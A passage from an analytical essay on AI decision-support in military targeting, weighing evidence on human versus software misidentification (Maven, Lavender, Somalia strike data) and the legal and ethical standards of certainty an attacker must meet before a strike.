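Much of the best evidence comes from the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that works for the US military and has studied about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm. Lewis (2018) reports that misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. In one case, US forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. In another, a sniper took a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. Soldiers also misidentify each other. Friendly fire caused 17 percent of US casualties in the main fighting in Iraq in 2003.

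*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) divides these mistakes into two types. In a misperception, soldiers mistake something innocent for a threat. In a misassociation, they have correct information about a real target but attach it to the wrong person or place. For example, a drone crew following a fighter's car may switch to a similar car without noticing.

*“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) examines the US military's assessments of civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. It cites a New York Times finding that misidentification played a part in only 4 percent of the cases the military accepted as credible. At the sites that reporters visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The reporters did not visit a random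 sample, so 17 percent may be too high for the whole campaign. But the military's figure is probably too low, because analysts who wrongly believe that a dead man was a fighter will not record him as a civilian casualty.

One of the records shows how such a belief can survive contrary evidence. A US task force north of Raqqa decided that white bags in a walled compound contained material for explosives. It hit a truck leaving the compound, saw what looked like secondary explosions, and took them as confirmation. It then got approval to bomb three buildings. A later review found that there had been no secondary explosions and that the site was probably a cotton gin.

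None of these figures measures how often people misidentify targets, because they count only incidents in which civilians were harmed. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, and misidentification causes half of the incidents that harm civilians. If 20 strikes harm civilians, the army misidentified the target in 10 of them, or 1 percent of all strikes. If 200 strikes harm civilians, it misidentified the target in 100 of them, or 10 percent of all strikes. CNA's figure of half fits either case, so comparing it with the 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender cannot show whether people or software make fewer mistakes.

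### Mistakes that AI might prevent

The argument that AI makes fewer mistakes than people is most convincing for specific human mistakes that software could catch. Lewis and Ilachinski propose several such tools. To prevent misassociation, software could compare the vehicle a drone is tracking with earlier images and warn the crew if it seems to be a different one. Drone operators often zoom in just before a strike and can miss someone walking into the area, so a detector could keep watching a wider view. Software could also compare the latest images with the ones staff used to estimate civilian harm and point out changes, such as extra cars outside a building.

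Some evidence suggests that these tools could work. According to Lawfare, a Maven algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes during a live US raid whom the human screeners had all missed, although more than half of Maven's detections at the time were wrong. Lewis and Ilachinski report that Australian forces have run field experiments with software that recognises protected emblems and found it useful.

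They also ask whether AI could have prevented the 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. An alert about people entering the courtyard might have given commanders time to look again. The aid worker's car had stopped at the aid organisation's office that day. US analysts routinely note visits to suspicious places, but they had no equivalent process for visits that suggest a driver is harmless. Software could record those visits if someone gave it the addresses of aid organisations.

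Lewis and Ilachinski argue for building certain tools, but they did not measure how many deaths the tools would prevent. The best-known systems, such as Lavender and Maven, mainly help armies find and process more targets.

The consequences of an error depend on what the tool is used for. If an alert system misses a child walking into the target area, the crew is no worse off than without it, unless they have stopped looking for themselves. A false alarm delays a strike. A system that proposes targets can list a civilian whom nobody would otherwise have suspected. Evidence that AI can help people reject bad targets is therefore weak support for using it to propose targets.

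### What would test the comparison

In a fair test, two groups of analysts with similar training would judge the same cases, and only one group would have the software. Both would need the same time, sources and rules for when to attack. The testers would have to know the correct answer for every case, and they would count missed targets as well as wrong approvals, since a group can avoid all wrong approvals by approving nothing.

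The test would also have to be fairly large. If analysts approve a share *p*₁ of non-targets without the software and *p*₂ with it, the number of non-targets each group must review is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the software halves wrong approvals from 5 to 2.5 percent, the test needs about 900 non-targets in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. An army could test that many in a series of exercises.

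No armed force appears to have published a test of whether people make fewer mistakes with the software than without it. The figures that put Maven behind human analysts at recognising tanks compare the software alone with people. The US Army exercises in which 20 people matched a cell of 2,000 measured efficiency. In Israel, an internal audit found that one language-processing tool was less accurate than a human officer would have been, according to two people who spoke to The Washington Post. That result is weak evidence about the other tools.

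An army should also compare AI with other ways of reducing mistakes. From 2009, international forces in Afghanistan used CNA's analysis of past incidents to change their rules for air strikes and checkpoints. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year and continued to fall. Some of the most useful changes were simple. In one case, a helicopter crew saw two people digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. There was no urgent need to fire, so the crew moved to get a better view and saw that they were children. AI could spare civilians without identifying anything itself if it gives analysts more time for checks like this, but that benefit disappears if commanders use the time for more strikes.

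Even a well-designed exercise could not show how an army will use the software in a war. That requires data from real campaigns on both the rate and the total number of wrong strikes. In 2013, for example, President Obama defended drones as more precise than conventional air power. But a study by Larry Lewis, reported in Common Dreams (2013), used military data from Afghanistan in 2010 and 2011 and found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by conventional aircraft to cause civilian casualties per engagement. A precise weapon does not protect people whom its crew has mistaken for the enemy. The study doesn't prove that drones caused the difference, however, because the two kinds of aircraft may have flown different missions.

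### Israel's claim

Israel's statement that its tools reduced collateral damage is hard to test because the army changed its rules at about the same time. The Washington Post reports that analysts originally needed two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction. At the start of the war the army reduced this to one, and in some cases soldiers attacked people without any confirmation. The army also raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, said that in 2014 the limit was one civilian for a senior militant. Officers reported a limit of 15 or 20 for a junior militant in the Gaza war.

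The number of targets rose even more sharply. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year, and the Gospel system produced 100 a day.

Each tool could still have made individual decisions more accurate. According to two people familiar with the work, the army uses software that analyzes drone footage and phone signals to estimate how many civilians are in an area. These estimates may well be more accurate than an officer's guess. But if the rules permit a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, a more accurate estimate of 15 deaths doesn't save anyone. The army says its assessments comply with the law of armed conflict. Outsiders can't check its claim that the tools reduced harm unless it publishes results for comparable strikes with and without them.

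Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America offers a different defence, arguing that the faster Israel destroys its enemy's capabilities, the shorter the war and the fewer the casualties. The war had lasted 14 months when he said this, but nobody can observe how long it would have lasted without AI.

### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct attempt to look for an effect on civilian deaths concerns Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, an analysis for The Intercept and Airwars, compares the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures, from which the deaths per strike follow:

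| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

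Chance alone could explain the increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians. The share rose from one in seven (about nine of 64 strikes) to one in five (about 31 of 153). With so few cases, the 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 4 percentage points to a rise of about 17.

The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased the number of strikes and the danger to civilians, even without AI.

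Strikes were already increasing before Maven could have had much effect. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as the year before. Trump's first year was almost over when Maven arrived.

The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Some of the 153 may not have involved Maven, and Shabibi acknowledges that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". Even a full list might not allow a fair comparison between AI and people, because commanders may use the software in harder cases.

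Death counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command admitted to two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, while Airwars' highest estimate was nearly 70 times that.

The headline is therefore accurate about the order of events but suggests more than the data can show. The analysis has better support for its statement that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. The problems that prevent anyone from blaming Maven for the increase would also hide a benefit. For example, if looser rules alone would have caused 100 deaths, Maven might have prevented 21 of them. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply contains no figures to support this.

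### The van at Barisha

A single strike can show how mistakes happen even if it can't establish an error rate. During the 2019 raid at Barisha, US helicopters killed two of the three men in a van that Maven had flagged. The survivor said the men were farm labourers, but the Pentagon maintained that they were enemy fighters who had ignored warning shots.

NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) draws on a redacted military report about the case. US forces watched the van drive 165 metres towards their position without trying to stop it. An aircraft then fired warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of it. Even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had only two or three seconds to react on an unlit road. A pilot believed that explosions after the strike meant there were weapons on board, but the report could not establish what caused the explosions.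 The only evidence the Pentagon produced that the men were fighters was the troops' judgement that night. Larry Lewis called the strike a misidentification.

If Lewis is right, it is hard to say whether this was a human error or an AI error. People decided that the van was hostile, and a test of the detector would have counted the alert as a success. But without the alert, they might not have noticed the van until it was closer, when they might have seen who was inside or fired more quickly.

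The case also shows how long AI's role in a strike can stay hidden. NPR's article doesn't mention Maven, and the public learned of Maven's part in the raid only in 2026, from Katrina Manson's book.

### Bo's objection

Marta Bo, a researcher in international law, argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that comparing human with machine error is misleading. She is replying to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who argues that autonomous weapons could identify targets more accurately because they lack human biases and emotions. Bo's objection also covers decision support. Armed forces mostly combine people with software. People choose the labels and features a model learns from, and the model's output then shapes what other people see and decide. Earlier mistakes in this process may make an operator's final mistake almost inevitable.

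Blame can be hard to assign, and accounts still differ on which part of the system failed when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Kahn and colleagues treat it as a case of people rejecting a correct machine identification. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the ship's combat system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter jet and that the crew deferred to it. In both accounts, the crew had information that should have stopped them.

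Bo also points out that there are no public statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's, and no agreement on what error rate is acceptable. Accuracy at recognising objects leaves out much of what the law requires of a person, such as judging whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

These are good reasons to distrust a claim that software scores 95 percent and soldiers 84. Researchers can still compare a team that has the software with one that doesn't, because they can count each team's final mistakes without dividing them between people and machines. Medical researchers can compare doctors with and without a diagnostic tool in the same way. Bo's objection therefore doesn't defeat the second step of the comparative argument if that step is about teams. This kind of test also fits Bo's own view that the real question is how people and machines work together.

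Armed forces could also collect the missing statistics on human performance. In Afghanistan, CNA tracked the monthly share of strikes that harmed civilians. In January 2011 it noticed that the rates were rising for several types of operation and alerted headquarters. Headquarters changed its practices, and the rates fell again. An army that kept such records before and after it introduced AI would at least have a baseline, although it would still have to account for changes in rules and missions.

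### One flaw in many strikes

Two armies can have the same average error rate and pose very different risks. Suppose that each strikes 1,000 targets and gets 20 wrong on average. In one army, many analysts err independently, so the total will be between 11 and 29 about 95 percent of the time. In the other, everyone relies on the same model, which has a 90 percent chance of making no mistakes and a 10 percent chance of containing a flaw that misidentifies 200 targets, perhaps by treating water tankers as fuel lorries.

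Independent analysts may also disagree about a water tanker, and their disagreement is a reason to look again. If 50 analysts consult the same model, they all get the same answer, which can look like strong confirmation. Israel's intelligence reports reportedly made this harder to spot because they did not tell senior commanders whether a recommendation came from a person or an algorithm.

Human mistakes are often less scattered than the example assumes. In PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*, Lewis says he has seen the same patterns "over and over again" in thousands of strikes. A bad procedure can spread an error much as a bad model does. US forces at checkpoints used green lasers to warn drivers. Some drivers took green as a signal to go, and soldiers fired on them when they didn't stop. In Afghanistan, forces stopped firing warning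 shots because a few had hurt civilians, but this increased the total harm because soldiers had lost one of their few ways to warn people.

Developers can correct a software flaw for every user at once, whereas changing the habits of thousands of soldiers takes much longer. But someone has to discover the flaw first, and the damage until then depends on the pace of strikes. If a flaw makes 4 percent of strikes hit the wrong target and takes ten days to find, an army that carries out ten strikes a day will hit four wrong targets in that time. At about 342 strikes a day, the US average in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, it will hit about 137.

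*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* objects that the Pentagon has no rule requiring a pause and an independent audit after grave civilian harm. In the example, stopping after one day would reduce the number of wrong strikes from 137 to about 14. Pausing the whole campaign would also leave real targets free to carry out attacks, so an army would have good reason to suspend only the faulty tool. It could do that only if it had recorded which strikes relied on the tool.

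## How certain the law requires an attacker to be

The law of armed conflict governs individual attacks and sets no maximum error rate for a targeting system. Its rules cover whom an attacker may aim at, what to do in case of doubt, and how carefully to check. Most of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

### Distinction, doubt and verification

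Article 48 contains the principle of distinction. Each side must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct its operations only against the military ones. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage at the time. Whether a bridge is a lawful target can therefore change from week to week.

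Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 applies the same rule to objects normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, when it is unclear whether the enemy is using them for military action. Neither article defines how much doubt triggers the rule.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains that this is a duty to make an effort, not to guarantee a result. When states negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, they rejected a draft requiring attackers to "ensure" that their targets were military, because that seemed unrealistic. An army can therefore hit a school without breaking this duty if it made every feasible check, and can break the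 duty even when it hits a real missile launcher if it skipped an easy check.

The United States and Iran signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel did not sign. All three are still bound by customary international law, which arises from what states do in the belief that the law requires it. Lawyers generally accept that the principle of distinction and the duty to verify are part of custom, but the presumption of civilian status is more contested. The Pentagon rejected the presumption as custom in the 2016 edition of its law of war manual. In 2023 it revised the manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

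Secrecy makes it hard to establish what customary law requires beyond this. In the thesis *Know Your Enemy*, Marchant (2019) compares the United States, Britain and Germany, which all keep their targeting procedures largely classified. Marchant argues that over two decades better surveillance technology has raised the standard of intelligence expected of an attacker, but that no clear rule has emerged.

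### How much doubt is too much

If any doubt at all ruled out an attack, armies could hardly fight, because some doubt nearly always remains. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, conclude from long state practice that an attack can be lawful despite some doubt. They also find no opposition to a minimum, which is that an attacker may not act on speculation. Between these limits, the wording varies widely, as a comparison by Sari shows:

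| Source | How certain the attacker must be |
|---|---|
| Red Cross commentary on the protocol | Must seek more information even if there is only slight doubt |
| France and Spain | Reasonably certain |
| Norway | The target is more likely than not to be lawful |
| United Kingdom | No "substantial doubt" |
| United States | Honest, good-faith belief, not "mere speculation" |
| Israel's Supreme Court, on civilians accused of taking part in the fighting | Thoroughly verified information, with a "heavy" burden on the army |

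Only Norway's standard is easy to express as a number (above 50 percent). The British manual adds that the rule on doubt does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Under the US manual, being a man of military age is not enough by itself to make someone a target. Confirming that a marked person is male, reportedly the only identity check left for Lavender's junior targets, therefore does little to resolve doubt about whether he is a fighter.

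Some of the best-known standards are policy, not law. US forces adopted "positive identification" for ground combat at the start of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and defined it as reasonable certainty that a proposed target is a legitimate military target. "Near certainty" comes from a 2013 White House policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss argue that such rules can demand more than the law does, so they don't prove what the law requires. A government can also loosen them without changing the law, as the Trump administration did for parts of Somalia.

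The term "reasonable certainty" doesn't by itself show whether a rule is procedural or legal, since France's legal manual also uses it. Following the procedure doesn't always satisfy the law, either. Sari cites a warning that one intelligence source may be enough for a formal positive identification without showing that the object is a lawful target.

### A sliding scale

Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, reject the search for one threshold. They argue that the more valuable a target is, the more uncertainty the law tolerates. They express this as

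V_E × P_E > V_H × P_H

where V_E is the value of the military effect the attacker wants, P_E the probability of achieving it, V_H the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be civilian, and P_H the probability of that harm. P_E depends on whether the attacker has identified the target correctly, whether the weapon works, and whether the death or damage would really have the desired effect. Killing a commander may achieve little if a deputy takes over the same day.

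A simplified case shows how the scale behaves. If the weapon is equally likely to kill the man whoever he is, and a fighter's death would certainly have the desired effect, the attack is lawful when the probability *p* that he is a fighter satisfies

p > V_H / (V_E + V_H)

If the harm of killing a civilian weighs four times as much as the military gain, *p* must exceed 80 percent. If the gain weighs nine times as much as the harm, *p* need only exceed 10 percent, so the attacker could strike a man who is very probably a civilian.

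Schmitt and Schauss warn against using their formula for actual calculations, and their ban on speculative attacks might rule out the last case. But the formula itself sets no minimum level of certainty. The presumption in Article 50 would mean little if a valuable enough target could outweigh almost any doubt.

Schmitt and Schauss discuss an earlier proposal by the legal scholar Adil Haque, which sets a minimum level of certainty. The evidence that someone is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence that he is not, and it must be substantial enough to justify forming a belief at all. Above that minimum, the certainty Haque requires rises steeply as the target's military value falls, because he considers killing an innocent person worse than sparing a dangerous one who may go on to kill. Geoffrey Corn, another legal scholar, borrows from US constitutional law on searches. He proposes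 fixed steps that require the least evidence for enemy soldiers and equipment, more for normally civilian objects, and the most for civilians suspected of fighting. Schmitt and Schauss reply that their approach is closer to existing law than Haque's moral philosophy or Corn's steps.

Their argument relies on a debatable analogy to the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the military advantage. That rule concerns bystanders near a real target. The rule of distinction forbids aiming at civilians however much an army would gain, so it isn't obvious that a target's value should offset doubt about who he is. Still, any rule that tolerates some doubt will allow some mistaken attacks, and urgency surely matters. A crew with seconds to stop a launcher can't investigate for as long as an analyst choosing which house to bomb next week.

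Haque agrees with Schmitt and Schauss that an attacker needs more certainty when the target is less valuable. Israeli officers said the military did the reverse, checking senior commanders carefully in earlier wars but spending only seconds on each suspected junior militant in Gaza. If their account is right, the practice is hard to defend even under the sliding scale, the more permissive of the two theories.

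### Where false positives arise

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies to every step at which a civilian could wrongly become a target, including steps that come long before a reviewer sees a name. First, lawyers and commanders decide which class of people or objects they may attack, such as members of a particular armed group. This is legal qualification. Classification then decides who belongs to the class, and identification and location find that person. Wolf further divides classification into three parts:

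| Stage | How a false positive arises | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Legal qualification | The army wrongly treats a class of civilians as lawful targets | Assess the class as carefully as for an attack without AI |
| Classification: method | The army chooses a method that makes more mistakes than another | Use the more accurate method, even if it is slower |
| Classification: features | Civilians share the features that the system looks for | Measure the errors, choose better features or raise the threshold |
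| Classification: use | The software malfunctions or a reviewer approves a wrong result | Correct the software; give reviewers training, time and evidence the system has not used |
| Identification and location | The system finds the wrong person or place | Use better identifying features or require a closer match |

The choice of features matters most for systems that score people. Some features are what make a target lawful. If someone is a lawful target because he transports ammunition for an armed group, a system that detects him doing so has found the legally relevant fact. Other features are proxies, which only tend to accompany that fact. Membership of a WhatsApp group does not make anyone a lawful target, even if many militants belong to it. A system can combine several weak proxies into a stronger one, but some civilians will still match the combination.

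Traditional targeting usually requires either classification or identification, but not both. A soldier can classify an enemy in uniform without knowing his name, and a team hunting a named commander only has to identify him because it already knows why he is a target. A system that scores a whole population and then tracks the people it has marked must do both, and an error in either step can lead to a strike on the wrong person. If 90 percent of the people on a list are militants, 90 percent of location alerts find the right person, and the two kinds of error are independent, only 81 percent of strikes will hit a militant whom the army meant to attack.

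The law requires only feasible precautions. Wolf considers a precaution feasible when the civilian harm it prevents outweighs the military disadvantage it causes, such as delay or missed targets. For example, a slower method might halve the number of wrong entries on a list of 1,000 people. If 200 entries were wrong, the method would remove 100 of them, and the law may well require the delay. If only 10 were wrong, it would remove five, which may not be enough to justify the same delay.

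An army can make this comparison only if it knows how often its system is wrong, so Wolf treats measuring the errors as the first precaution. An army that has never measured them therefore can't convincingly claim that a better check isn't worth the burden. Wolf doesn't specify what probability is high enough to attack.

### When a machine selects the target

Sari writes about autonomous weapons, but much of the analysis concerns the general duty to verify targets. The duty consists of four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the target is a military objective in law, and "individuation", which means confirming that the person or object about to be attacked is the one considered in the earlier steps. A commander may be right that missile launchers are lawful targets and still not know whether a sensor has found a launcher or a lorry.

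The duty to verify a target continues until the attack begins. Danish and Norwegian manuals state that placing someone on an approved target list does not fulfil this duty, and the British manual requires constant review of such lists. The strike on the school in Minab shows why, since commanders' approval of an outdated entry could not replace current information about the building.

An operator who launches an autonomous weapon to search for its own targets cannot complete the last task beforehand, because nobody yet knows which object the weapon will find. Sari's example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area, compares radar signals with a stored library and dives onto a match. The operator has already decided that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, and the weapon recognises them by the signal that defines the class. A bomb that searches camera images for several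 types of vehicle has a harder task, because it relies on learned visual features. These are proxies in Wolf's sense, and a lorry may have them too.

The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that people must make the legal determinations before they activate such a weapon. Sari objects that this would make every weapon of this type unlawful, which the Red Cross does not claim. On Sari's reading, a machine may lawfully carry out verification if it is reliable enough. A person must do it wherever that is feasible and would give greater confidence, unless the military disadvantage of the delay would far outweigh the added protection.

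Some lawyers reply that words such as "doubt" refer to a human state of mind. Sari argues that a weapon implements the presumption of civilian status if it does not attack whenever its confidence is below a set level. This argument is persuasive only if the weapon's confidence is well calibrated in the conditions where an army uses it. Such a threshold would rarely have prevented an attack by the US Air Force program that was 90 percent confident and right about 25 percent of the time.

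This argument is weaker for decision support. A person is there to review the recommendation before an attack, so an army can't claim that nobody was able to consider the particular target.

### A list that is 90 percent right

Suppose an officer knows only that a man is on a list of militants, and that 90 percent of the list's entries are correct. The officer's best estimate is then a 90 percent chance that the man is a militant. That would meet Norway's standard but not the one in the Red Cross commentary, and "reasonable certainty" could be read either way.

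The duty to verify also covers what else the officer could feasibly have found out. In a hypothetical list of 1,000 people, 900 are militants. Analysts look for separate evidence on each person, such as a witness or an intercepted call, and find it for 700, of whom 690 are militants. The other 300 include 210 militants and 90 civilians. Before the check, each person had a 90 percent chance of being a militant. Afterwards, the chance is about 99 percent for the 700 and 70 percent for the other 300. An officer who relies on the original 90 percent leaves out the information that separates the two groups.

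A familiar puzzle in legal philosophy raises the same problem. If 900 of the 1,000 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard and nobody can tell which, each prisoner is 90 percent likely to be guilty. Yet most people think a court should not convict any of them on that basis, because none of the evidence is about any particular prisoner. Likewise, under Haque's second condition, the evidence can be too thin to justify believing that a man is a militant even when he probably is one.

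The comparison with a trial has limits, because an attack is not a punishment and soldiers can't wait for the evidence a court would expect. They also rely on statistical evidence all the time. As Wolf points out, even an enemy uniform is only a proxy, since the law allows attacks on soldiers because they belong to the armed forces. But a uniform is a more reliable proxy than changing phones, since soldiers wear uniforms because they are soldiers, while people change phones for many reasons.

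A list that is 90 percent right can therefore justify investigating a man, but it can justify attacking him only if no further check is feasible and the remaining doubt is low enough. The standards disagree on how low that doubt must be. Further checks are usually feasible when an army plans to bomb a suspected junior militant at home, since he poses no immediate threat there and analysts have time to look further. Israel's army accepts that such checks are needed, since its stated procedure rules out attacking anyone on the basis of Lavender alone.

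### Numbers and judgement

Some lawyers fear that figures like these will replace the judgement the law depends on. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) is mainly concerned with the decision whether expected civilian harm is excessive. Commanders who rely on software for parts of that decision may gradually lose the ability to make it themselves, and may approve attacks that an algorithm's output supports but the law doesn't allow. One of Dorsey's examples, which predates the current systems, is the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", the number of expected civilian deaths above which a US strike needed higher-level approval. It was meant to send hard cases to senior officers, but people who use such a number every day may start to treat anything below it as acceptable.

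Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, expects AI to change how armed forces apply the law. Today's standard is that of a reasonable commander acting in good faith. Because software needs exact instructions, states will have to turn legal terms into measurable quantities, and Vestner thinks the standard will probably shift towards statistical certainty at set levels of probability. Some terms are hard to measure. A civilian loses protection only by an act meant to help one side against the other, and no sensor can observe what an act is meant to do. Vestner expects states to infer it from behaviour, but even a precise score for a man's movements would not show whether he is driving to a militant's house at night to deliver ammunition or insulin.

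A counterargument is that judgement without numbers can hide doubt. A file that calls a man an "operative" does not show whether the analyst was 60 or 95 percent sure. Two officers may both say they are "reasonably certain" and mean quite different things, and nobody can check either claim. Vestner notes that quantification forces states to clarify how they apply the law to specific situations, whereas the current rules leave them wide discretion. Wolf's test of feasibility would also be hard to apply without an estimate of how many errors a precaution prevents.

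Dorsey's concern is strongest for proportionality, because whether 15 civilian deaths would be excessive is a value judgement that no measurement can settle. The case for using numbers is strongest for identity. Once lawyers have defined membership of an armed group, whether a man belongs to one is largely a question of fact, so an estimate of the probability that he does can be accurate or inaccurate. But the number has to be a real estimate of probability, and a Lavender score may not be one.

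Before an attack, analysts could estimate the chance that they have identified each target correctly and record it with their evidence about that person or building. Investigators could later compare these estimates with what they find. If only seven in ten of the targets that analysts called "reasonably certain" turned out to be correct, commanders would know how often analysts had been wrong when they used the phrase. This comparison would work better for buildings than for people, whose status often remains disputed after a strike.

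## Whether any error rate is low enough

The law of armed conflict sets no maximum error rate, but there is a simple way to calculate one, by comparing the harm of killing someone who is not a fighter with the harm of sparing a fighter. John Kaplan, a law professor, applied the same reasoning to criminal trials in *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968).

### Weighing the two mistakes

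Call the cost of a wrongful killing A, the cost of sparing a real fighter B, and the probability that a man is a fighter *p*. Attacking him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, and sparing him has an expected cost of p × B. Attacking is the less costly choice only above the same threshold as in the simplified sliding scale, written here as

p > A / (A + B)

If a wrongful killing is ten times as bad as sparing a fighter, *p* must exceed 91 percent. Ten to one is also the ratio in the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. At 99 to 1, *p* must exceed 99 percent.

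The size of B depends on what the man would go on to do. Suppose killing a junior militant prevents a twentieth of a death on average, while killing a senior commander prevents two. If all deaths count equally, the threshold is 95 percent for the junior militant and 33 percent for the commander. If, as Haque argues, killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death, both figures are too low. If it is ten times worse, the thresholds rise to 99.5 and 83 percent.

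We can also use the formula to infer from an army's choice of targets how it weighs the two errors. An army that attacks people who are 90 percent likely to be fighters is acting as if a wrongful killing were at most nine times as bad as sparing a fighter, even if it has never discussed the ratio.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes that the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose that killing a non-fighter counts as 10 times as bad as sparing a fighter, and an army attacks 100 people whom its software rates as 95 percent likely to be fighters. If 95 of them are fighters, the five wrongful killings amount to 50 units of harm, compared with 95 for sparing everyone. If only 80 are fighters, the wrongful killings amount to 200 units, compared with 80 for sparing everyone.

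It also assumes that people agree on how bad each kind of error is. In practice, the army chooses the ratio, but civilians on the other side suffer the wrongful killings, while the army's own soldiers and citizens are in danger from the fighters it spares. An army that sets the ratio alone therefore has a reason to set it low.

A more serious gap is that the formula compares only attacking now with never attacking. Suppose a man is 92 percent likely to be a fighter and the ratio is again 10 to 1. Attacking has an expected loss of 0.80 and sparing him 0.92, so he passes the threshold for attack. But analysts could spend a day on a check that clears 80 percent of civilians and, by mistake, 5 percent of fighters. Waiting for the check lowers the expected loss to about 0.28, even with a 10 percent chance of losing track of the man in the meantime. Passing the threshold therefore shows only that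 attacking now is better than never attacking.

Finally, the formula leaves out bystanders. If C is the expected cost of harm to them, the condition becomes

p > (A + C) / (A + B)

With A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0.5, the threshold rises from 91 to 95 percent. If C is larger than B, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, so the attack is wrong even if the man is certainly a fighter, and lowering the error rate can't justify it. A strike that reached the reported limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in Gaza would fail this test unless killing the militant prevented a similar number of deaths. Some ethicists consider unintended deaths less bad than intended ones, which would lower C but not reduce it to zero.

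### Statistical evidence about an individual

Some philosophers deny that a high probability is enough, even if it is well calibrated. They disagree about what is missing in cases like the prison yard, where 900 of 1,000 prisoners attacked a guard.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that evidence against a person must have a suitable causal connection to the fact it is meant to prove. A witness's report that a man fired a mortar has this connection if she made it because she saw him fire, but the percentage of people in his district who are fighters does not.

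David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher discuss a related test, called sensitivity, in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the person been innocent. A genuine video of a man firing a mortar is sensitive, because it would not exist if he had stayed at home. Membership of a militant's WhatsApp group is much weaker evidence, since an innocent cousin or neighbour might belong to it too.

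A score like Lavender's falls between the video and prison yard examples. It uses records of a man's own behaviour, but much of that behaviour might have been the same if he were a civilian. Reviewers can apply the test to each item in a file by asking whether it would probably look different if he were not a fighter.

Frederick Schauer replies in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that all evidence depends on generalisations. A court believes a witness partly because witnesses in similar conditions are usually right. If a profile were right 99 percent of the time and witnesses 90 percent, an army that trusted only witnesses because they offered a better kind of evidence would attack ten wrong people in every hundred instead of one.

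Enoch and his colleagues don't think courts should accept more mistakes just to have sensitive evidence. They defend the distinction by its effect on incentives. If a court convicts people because of the group they belong to, obeying the law does little to protect them. Similarly, in war, if knowing a militant and moving house often are enough to get a man killed, he gains little safety by refusing to join.

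A stricter objection comes from the ethics of war. According to the philosopher Jeff McMahan, people are liable to defensive killing only if they are morally responsible for an unjust threat. A score can be evidence that someone is liable, but even a very high score can't make him liable. On this view, attacking an innocent man who has a 99 percent score still wrongs him, although the attacker may have a good excuse.

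Defenders of the weighing view can accept that such a man is wronged and still say the attack was the right decision given the evidence. Never risking a wrongful killing would rule out almost all warfare, with or without AI. The objection is strongest when an army could find better evidence about the individual but uses the score to avoid looking for it.

### Errors that fall on the same people

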